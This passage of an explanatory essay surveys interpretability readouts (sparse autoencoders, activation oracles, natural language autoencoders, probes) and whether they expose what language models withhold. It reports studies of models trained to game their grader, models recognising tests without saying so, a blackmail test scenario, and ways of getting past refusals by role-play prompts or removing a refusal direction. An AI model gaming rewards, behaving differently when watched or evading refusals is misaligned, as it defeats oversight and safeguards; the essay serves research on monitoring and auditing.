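ĥ = b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + …

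Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and a description that long would be no easier to read than the activation. The penalty pushes the SAE to use fewer features at a time, so it learns features that recur across many texts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

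The features come without names, so a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration published by Anthropic in October 2023, extracted many understandable features from a one-layer model.

Even a sparse description may contain dozens of features, and the strongest are often the least informative because they respond to punctuation or common grammar. Researchers can correct for this in the way that search engines weight rare words, by multiplying a feature's strength by the logarithm of its rarity:

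score(i) = strength(i) × ln(1 / share of tokens on which the feature is active)

A feature for first-person pronouns with a strength of 12 that is active on one token in five scores 12 × ln 5, or about 19. A feature for female speakers with a strength of 4 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 4 × ln 1000, or about 28, and moves ahead of it. An auditor of the gender model who reads the list from the top would then reach the secret sooner.

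The auditor still depends on the SAE having a feature for the relevant concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on general text and applied it to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in its grader, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader. Earlier work had found such a feature only when the SAE's training data included the documents that taught the model about the flaws.

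The dictionary may also be unnecessary. The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so that nobody can read the neurons directly. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that early model's last layer made sense, but 99–100% did in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that this extends to language models. If so, researchers could read much of a network without training an SAE, although they would still need to interpret the list of active neurons.

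### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes an activation and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended it to more kinds of training data and tested it on models with secrets.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. To use it, researchers run the target on some text and save the activations of one or more tokens. They then write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, they add one saved activation at each placeholder after the second layer. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the new activation is

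h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the activation it joins. If v is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and h has a length of 10, the researchers add (6, 8). The scaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, and also the difference between two activations.

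An untrained copy usually can't interpret such an input, so researchers train it on questions whose answers they know. Pan and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant has a hidden instruction about how to behave. In one, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the assistant agrees, and the user asks whether it has any ideas to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

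Karvonen and colleagues added two more kinds of data. They turned seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations, a task that needs no labels and can use any text. The data had about a million examples in total, and training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end GPU. They compared about three data mixtures on each of twelve combinations of model and task, and the full mixture was best in ten.

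In all of this training, the right answer either appears in the text or follows from it. The tests were harder because the secrets were only in the target's weights. One set of targets was 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had built along with the gender model. These models hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that uses activations named it 4% of the time. On a Llama model that follows encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The oracle had never seen activations from any of these further-trained models, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks.

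*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in this recipe, including problems with Pan and colleagues' conversations and with the task of predicting nearby tokens. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once, text that the target wrote itself, and a stronger injected signal. According to the paper, a better task without labels should bring larger gains, if anyone can find one. The paper also warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text.

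Questions put to an oracle can also hint at the answer. If someone asks whether the target model classifies the user as a Russian speaker, the question itself introduces Russian, and the oracle may answer yes because the idea is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple changes of wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%.

### Natural language autoencoders

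Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a question, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA has one part that describes the activation and another that rebuilds it from the description, but an NLA's description is text.

Both parts start as copies of the target. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only this explanation. It is cut off after the layer from which the activation came, and a final linear step turns its last activation into a guess at the original. If z is the explanation and AR(z) is the guess, the reconstruction loss is the average of

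‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the reasoning behind this. Nobody knows what an activation really contains, so nobody can mark an explanation right or wrong, but anyone can check whether it was enough to rebuild the activation.

Training directly on this loss did not work, because a fresh copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore trained on summaries first. They cut texts off at random points, saved the activation of the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of the text that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

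The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and an explanation earns a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it with less error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from these explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point, so that its text stays readable.

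The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guesses the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to 0.6–0.8. As the score rose, the explanations became more informative on tests with known answers, such as identifying properties of the text, though some gains were small. For example, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6's verbalizer on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

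### Why reconstruction rewards reporting everything

The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so its best estimate is the average of all the activations that would fit that explanation. The remaining error depends on how much those activations differ from one another, so a statement is rewarded if it narrows them down.

Suppose a user's gender shifts an activation by 0.2 in one direction for women and 0.2 in the opposite direction for men, and that users are evenly split. If the explanation leaves out gender and gives no other clue to it, the reconstructor's best guess is the midpoint, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the squared error. With a total variance of 0.5, stating the gender raises the fraction explained by 0.04/0.5, or 0.08. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the gender stated, so stating a fact that a developer had trained the model to withhold would add the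 same reward if the fact shifted the activation by the same amount.

The method is attractive for finding unknown problems because researchers don't need to know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts entirely in English. The method's explanations mentioned the language long before the reply began, and in the Russian case even before the prompt mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker writing in English. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. An activation oracle would have needed a question, and it is hard to see which one would have led the researchers to these examples.

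The same arithmetic limits what the method will find. If gender shifted the activation by only 0.02 each way, stating it would raise the fraction explained by 0.0008, and the verbalizer would do better to use its limited space for something else. The reward for stating a fact depends on the fact's share of the variance, not its importance. The J-lens results suggest that the two can differ greatly, since the small part of a concept's representation that the lens captured had most of the effect on what the model reported. The verbalizer also gets no reward for stating a fact that the model holds in its weights but isn't using on the current text.

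The loss doesn't require the explanations to mean what they appear to mean, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To check the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The explanations still contain confabulations (false but plausible claims), so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and don't rely on single details.

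They also tested whether changing an explanation changes the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran the reconstructor on both versions, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

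In a second experiment, the edit did not include the answer. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did. The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

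### Testing for unstated awareness of evaluation

Developers test models in staged situations before release, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 also recognised tests without mentioning it.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation of each token's activation, and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. If it judged that any of them did, the researchers counted the response as showing awareness of being tested. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. A separate judge checked the text of the responses for the same awareness.

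Nobody can observe what the model believes about its situation, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare the measure with. Instead, they made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

Anthropic first compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness of being tested was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any awareness. Anthropic reported 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Measured awareness was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The method marked two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the company's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

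Next, the researchers took a direction that represents being tested and either added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations in this experiment, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This may partly reflect the verbalizer's ability to report a concept the researchers had just inserted, which is a weaker result than detecting one that arose by itself.

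Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The three results make it likely that the measure responds to something real, but the percentages are relative and uncalibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested a fifth of the time. The rule that one marked token in 50 is enough to mark a response is arbitrary, and it magnifies small error rates. If the judge wrongly marked one explanation in a thousand, independently of the others, it would wrongly mark about 5% of responses. The comparison with real use suggests that the rate of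 false alarms is no higher than that, but the magnification is still a reason to compare evaluations with one another and not to read much into any single figure.

The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. The statements took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed them. Even the explanations for tokens right next to a statement didn't mention it.

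### How far developers rely on these tools

These readouts take a lot of compute, which largely determines how developers use them. Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Training is also demanding, and the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Anthropic has therefore used NLAs mainly in pre-release audits, including those of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where investigators can choose which passages to read.

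Continuous monitoring needs a method that takes less compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Later layers use a reviewer model and then an investigating agent, and people respond to the findings.

Interest in practical tools has grown as hopes of fully explaining neural networks have faded. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what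 they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of models' activations.

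## The view that such methods also recover suppressed information

A model may leave something out of its answers because its developers trained it to. There is a simple argument that readouts will recover this information along with everything else:

1. Suppression changes what a model says more than it changes what the model represents.
2. A readout works on the activations, so it bypasses the step that decides what the model says.
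3. Nothing in a readout's training marks some content as off limits.

If these premises are true, a readout that works on permitted subjects should also work on forbidden ones.

The claim about suppression is empirical and the most disputed, because training could alter or erase what a model represents rather than suppress it. The claim about bypassing is partly true by construction, since a readout doesn't need the model to answer. But only experiments can show whether the activations contain the information in a form the readout has learned to read. The claim about off-limits content mostly follows from the training formulas. A linear probe's weights depend on activations and labels, and a natural language autoencoder is rewarded for explanations that help rebuild the activation. The claim is less certain for readouts that are themselves language models. An activation verbalizer starts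 as a copy of its target, so it may initially refuse the same subjects.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two entries, x and y. The first records the answer to a yes-or-no question, with x = 2 for yes and x = −2 for no. The second is 3 if the developer has trained the model to withhold the subject and 0 if not. The model scores three possible replies and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

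score("Yes") = x

score("No") = −x

score("I can't discuss that") = 2y − 1

Now suppose a researcher fits a linear probe using permitted questions only. Since y is always 0 in this data, its weight makes no difference to the fit, and the usual penalty on large weights sets it to 0. The result might be the probe s = 2x, which gives these probabilities:

| Subject and true answer | Activation | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" | Model declines | Probe's probability of yes |
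|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, yes | (2, 0) | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 98% |
| Permitted, no | (−2, 0) | 1.7% | 93.6% | 4.7% | 2% |
| Withheld, yes | (2, 3) | 4.7% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 98% |
| Withheld, no | (−2, 3) | 0.1% | 4.7% | 95.2% | 2% |

The model declines to answer 95% of the time on withheld subjects, but the probe recovers the answer exactly as it does on permitted ones, even though it was not trained on any withheld subjects.

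Even the output probabilities contain information about the answer. When the true answer is yes, "Yes" is still about 55 times as likely as "No", although both are unlikely. Real models show something similar without being trained to keep secrets. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the right answer is often among its high-probability tokens.

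The example assumes that the decision to withhold does not change x, but in a real model it may. Suppose that withholding adds a vector of length 3 to the activation, and that c is the cosine of the angle between this vector and the fact's direction. Then x shifts by 3c. If c is 0.1, x shifts by 0.3 to 2.3 or −1.7, and the probe is still right in both cases. If c is 0.8, x shifts by 2.4 to 4.4 or 0.4, and the probe outputs yes in both cases. A new probe could separate 4.4 from 0.4, but fitting it would require labelled examples of the withheld subject. The argument works best when c is small.

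If training instead erases x on withheld subjects, as unlearning aims to do, the activation is (0, 3) whether the answer is yes or no. The probe's score is then 0, and its probability is 50%. No other readout of this activation could do better, because the activation is the same in both cases.

Training might also weaken x without erasing it, leaving 0.2 for yes and −0.2 for no. How much a probe could then recover depends on how much x varies for unrelated reasons. If that variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the probe's AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.61, which is little better than guessing. So the premise about suppression can hold to different degrees, and a readout will be less accurate the less it holds.

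### Harmfulness and refusal

Real models seem to separate recognising a harmful request from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained to refuse harmful requests represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting that marks the start of the model's turn. The useful cases were those where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

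Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, while its activations at the end of the prompt were closer to those for other accepted requests. The first position therefore seems to encode harmfulness and the second refusal. The researchers took the difference between group averages at each position as a direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

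Zhao and colleagues then tested each direction by asking models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because "No" is also a typical refusal word. Harmful requests are more informative because the researchers report that adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model answered that the request was not harmful. A direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

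Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a detector that judges requests by the model's own harmfulness signal. On harmful requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also changed little after further training that made the models accept harmful requests.

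Later work suggests that the signals for harmfulness and refusal are also separated across layers. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests peaked at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal came mostly later, growing from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10. A readout from the middle layers of such a model would capture information about the request before most of the refusal signal had formed.

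The two signals also develop at different times in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from many stages of training. A linear probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 stages. Refusal came mostly from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, the version before post-training, while 95% of unrelated directions with similar statistics scored below 0.07. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model's refusals in the test and barely affected its moral judgements.

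The relationship between harmfulness and refusal is less clear in other models. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama 3.1 it seems to draw on moral content more broadly. Developers may also be able to change this relationship. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together so that either is harder for attackers to suppress, and reports that these directions transfer across five model families. But the method leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, so a fact represented there would presumably remain readable.

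A larger gap in this evidence is that harmfulness is a property of the request, while the developer wants to withhold the answer. A model can recognise that someone is asking how to make a pathogen, and refuse, without working out how to make one. Its activations would then contain the subject and the refusal but no instructions. These studies support the claim that a readout can bypass the deciding step, but they provide little evidence about whether the activations contain the answer.

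Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to detect whether factual statements were true, then applied them to the version trained as an assistant. On six sets of statements, their accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of probes trained on the assistant itself. The base model's refusal direction did not transfer as well. Removing it from the assistant reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the assistant's own refusal direction reduced them to 1%.

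Post-training therefore changed refusal much more than it changed the representation of truth. However, the statements covered facts that developers have no reason to suppress, such as which country a city is in. The result doesn't show what happens to a fact when developers train a model specifically to withhold it.

A model may also withhold something because its prompt tells it to. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that when models avoided a concept as instructed, linear probes could still detect it, with an average AUROC of 0.86. This support is weaker than it seems because an instruction to avoid a concept generally has to identify it, so the probes may partly have detected the instruction. The effect was strongest at the third layer, where a model is still processing the words of its prompt.

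### Predicting answers that models refuse to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested the argument on answers that models withhold. They asked the chat versions of three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, for numbers such as a country's average IQ or the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The models refused 63% of the time on average, ranging from 48% for Yi 6B to 88% for Gemma 2 2B.

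To get labels, the researchers first pressured the models into answering. One technique showed the model examples of similar questions with answers, and another used role-play. Separately, they ran each model on a neutral sentence that named the entity but not the attribute, and saved the activation of the last token at every layer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the pressured answers from the neutral activations. If A is a table with one row of activations per entity and v is the list of answers, the probe's weights are

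w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀv

where Aᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The calculation is the same for a country's population, which the larger Gemma always gave, as for its average IQ, which it refused to give 79% of the time. Only the numbers in v differ.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between the probe's predictions and the pressured answers for held-out entities. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For the average IQ of countries, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, the larger Gemma's correlations were around 0.7 on most attributes and above 0.9 on some, while the other two models' were noticeably lower. Predictions for political leaders and invented people were much less accurate.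 All these figures are for the best layer, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

In a second experiment, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes on the base versions of the models, which had no refusal training and answered directly, so fitting required no pressured answers. They then applied the probes to the activations of the refusing versions. For many attributes, especially those of countries, the predictions matched the refusing model's pressured answers about as well as in the first experiment. This supports the claim that refusal training leaves much of what a model represents in place. Someone with access to the base model may therefore not have to overcome the refusals at all.

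The third experiment asked whether the models use the information. The researchers had them compare pairs of entities, for instance by asking which of two countries has more income inequality, with up to 15,000 pairs for each type of entity. They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength θ(i) and assumes that the probability of choosing i over j is

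P(i over j) = e^θ(i) / (e^θ(i) + e^θ(j))

If i's strength is 1 and j's is 0, the model should choose i about 73% of the time. The larger Gemma's rankings of occupations by IQ and by share of women each had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. Shrivastava and Holtzman worry that such associations could shape advice that a model gives without refusing, such as what a user in a certain job should study. The comparisons don't test this, because the researchers also had to pressure the models into making them.

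What the probes recovered is also debatable. The labels are the models' answers under pressure, and Shrivastava and Holtzman say they neither have nor endorse correct values. Many of the attributes are ill-defined or impossible to measure reliably. A high correlation therefore shows that the probe can predict what the model would say, not that it has recovered a fact.

The pressure itself may also have produced some of the answers. The prompts that used examples contained random numbers, and when the researchers took activations from those prompts instead of from the neutral sentence, the correlations usually rose by more than 0.1. So part of what the models answered was not visible in their neutral representation of the entity.

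A probe for a withheld answer may also be reading a correlate of that answer. Suppose a model has no representation of national IQ but, when pressed, gives numbers that have a correlation of 0.9 with national wealth. A probe that reads wealth perfectly would then predict those numbers with a correlation of 0.9. Several of the other country attributes, including infant mortality, life expectancy and corruption, also tend to vary with wealth, so good results on all of them could reflect a single signal. Researchers could test this by comparing countries of similar wealth, or by checking whether a probe for infant mortality, which the larger Gemma refused to give in fewer than 10% of cases, predicts the IQ answers as well as the IQ probe does.

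For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. If a developer wants to hide a model's prejudices about countries, a probe that reconstructs them from wealth still exposes them. The distinction matters more for instructions and other detailed content, which nobody could reconstruct from one broad correlate. The experiments show that estimates a model refuses to give can be easy to read, but they cover only single numbers, and each probe needed answers for hundreds of entities before it could predict the rest. They don't establish whether refused instructions can be read as easily.

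### Facts that censored models deny

The censored Qwen3 models avoid some of these problems. Their developers, not researchers, trained them to withhold information, and there are independent records of what happened in Tiananmen Square. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward, and used other companies' models to compile and check the facts that good answers might mention.

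One of their methods was to train the models further on general honesty. In some training examples, the system prompt encouraged deception and the assistant answered honestly anyway. In others, the assistant admitted to having deceived the user in an earlier reply. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a fact as stated if more answers gave it correctly than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

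| Model | Facts stated | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, after honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |

The training data could not have taught the smaller model these facts, so it must have held them already. Honesty may explain less of the gain than the method's name suggests, because training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. The cause matters little to the argument about suppression, since the facts were in the model either way.

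Honesty training changes the model's weights, and the model still answers in words, so the method shows that the information survived suppression but not that anyone can read it from the activations. To read the activations, Casademunt and colleagues used a linear probe. They fitted it on pairs of exchanges in which the assistant made the same true statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They then applied it to the models' answers about the censored subjects.

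On the smaller model, the probe flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and 3% of the truthful ones. On the larger model, it flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on untruthful answers and the accuracy on truthful ones, was 83% for the smaller model and 71% for the larger. Both are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but in validation, on ten similar questions set aside for development, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

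A larger training set appears to help a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, in which a false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the same text. They tested the probes on six models developed in China, using the models' answers to the same 90 questions. All four kinds had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

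The test was easier than the earlier one because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. False answers on these subjects also often use official language, so the probes may have partly responded to tone. Even so, the result suggests that the earlier probes performed worse probably because they had learned a poor version of the distinction, rather than because the information was missing.

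Other readouts have been less successful. Casademunt and colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder trained on general text, and most of its active features only reflected the words in the model's input. If the argument's premises were enough on their own, the autoencoder should have done better, but one trained on general text may have no feature for a particular event in 1989.

None of the methods eliminated false answers. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted a fifth of the facts. It may know some of these facts and still withhold them, but it may have learned others wrongly from its training text. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Qwen3-8B-Base assigned a higher probability to the true statement than to false alternatives for eight of nine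 neutrally framed facts, but for only one of five provocatively framed ones. The two groups were small and contained different facts, but training the model to refuse as an assistant can't explain the difference, because this was a base model.

Despite these limits, the censored models are the clearest case of methods generalising to suppressed content. The researchers didn't plant the secrets, they could check the answers against outside evidence, and they trained their methods on other subjects. The refused IQ estimates lack an outside standard, and the studies of harmfulness don't concern the withheld content. The readouts used on the censored models are limited, though, because a truth probe only classifies statements that somebody else has supplied. It can help to confirm a guess about a suppressed event, but it can't describe an event that nobody has mentioned.

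### Who counts it as a leak

The recovered facts can be seen as a gain in honesty or as a leak, depending on who is judging, and in China the censor's view has legal force. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

To test whether refusals follow political concerns, researchers gave ten models the same requests about political activity, changing only the country. Models developed in China refused much more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even if the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found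 that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could help people organise.

Liu and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from regulation, because Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design. But here too, they found that the models represented the difference between criticism and organising, even though the models refused some requests of both kinds.

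A Chinese model can refuse a request about one country and answer the same request about another, but the formula for a probe would be the same for both. General honesty training also doesn't distinguish between a massacre that a state wants to hide and a method for making a pathogen that a laboratory wants to hide. A developer who welcomes the results on Tiananmen therefore has some reason to worry that the same methods could get around its own restrictions.

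How far the results on censored history apply to hazardous information depends on how similar the two kinds of suppression are. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training in these models may be relatively weak. Developers may have put more work into withholding hazardous information. They can also keep some of it out of the training data, so the model may never learn it. Questions about censored history don't test how well either precaution works.

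## The view that readouts often report the input or the reader's own guesses

A readout that produces a suppressed fact may not have recovered that fact from the target's activations. Suppose a prompt mentions Marie Curie, and a researcher gives the target's activations to an activation oracle and asks where this person was born. If the oracle answers "Warsaw", the target may have represented Warsaw as her birthplace. But the oracle is a language model that was also trained on text about Curie, so it may have recovered only her name from the activations and supplied the birthplace from its own training. If the prompt also mentioned Warsaw, the oracle may have recovered only that word. The answer is correct in all three cases, but it reflects the target's knowledge of her birthplace only in the first.

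Sceptics argue that much of the apparent success of such readouts comes from text recovered from the input and the reader's own knowledge. Their argument applies mainly to activation oracles and verbalizers. A linear probe can also mislead, but it has no pretrained knowledge from which to guess an answer.

### Passing the tests without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. A test can show that a reader conveys privileged information only if the reader would fail it without the activations.

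Li and colleagues checked the tests that earlier researchers had used. In these, the target processes a text that mentions, for example, a country, and the reader has to name that country's currency. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. Li and colleagues compared two readers with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the text and the question but no activations. One reader was trained with Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training.

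| Model | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The model without activations did at least as well as both readers, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes, which got credit if any of its many attempts contained the answer. These tests therefore can't show whether the trained reader used any of the target's knowledge.

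A reader doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues also asked whether it could reconstruct the text from the activations, which is called text inversion. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct each passage from the activations at the fifteenth layer, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text and the question. The ordinary Llama averaged 64% across the six kinds of question, while the trained reader averaged 61% with activations from the same layer. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the reader's average score. This explanation is especially plausible for activation oracles, because more than half of their training examples ask them to predict nearby words.

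### Invented people

To distinguish the target's knowledge from the reader's, researchers need facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues created biographies of fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music and board game. They trained targets on the biographies, then gave the targets' activations to readers that had never seen the biographies.

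In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person's name hinted at the country. The trained reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. In a third version, the names and attributes were both made up, and the reader scored zero on all six attributes. With activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, the readers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones, apparently because the readers were guessing from the names.

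The zero is harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. But Li and colleagues also tried the opposite mismatch, training a reader on the made-up facts and giving it activations from a target that had never learned them. A reader that only reported the target's knowledge should have failed. This reader averaged 27% across the attributes, about the same as the 24% it averaged with a target that had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the reader could have learned the possible values only from its own training.

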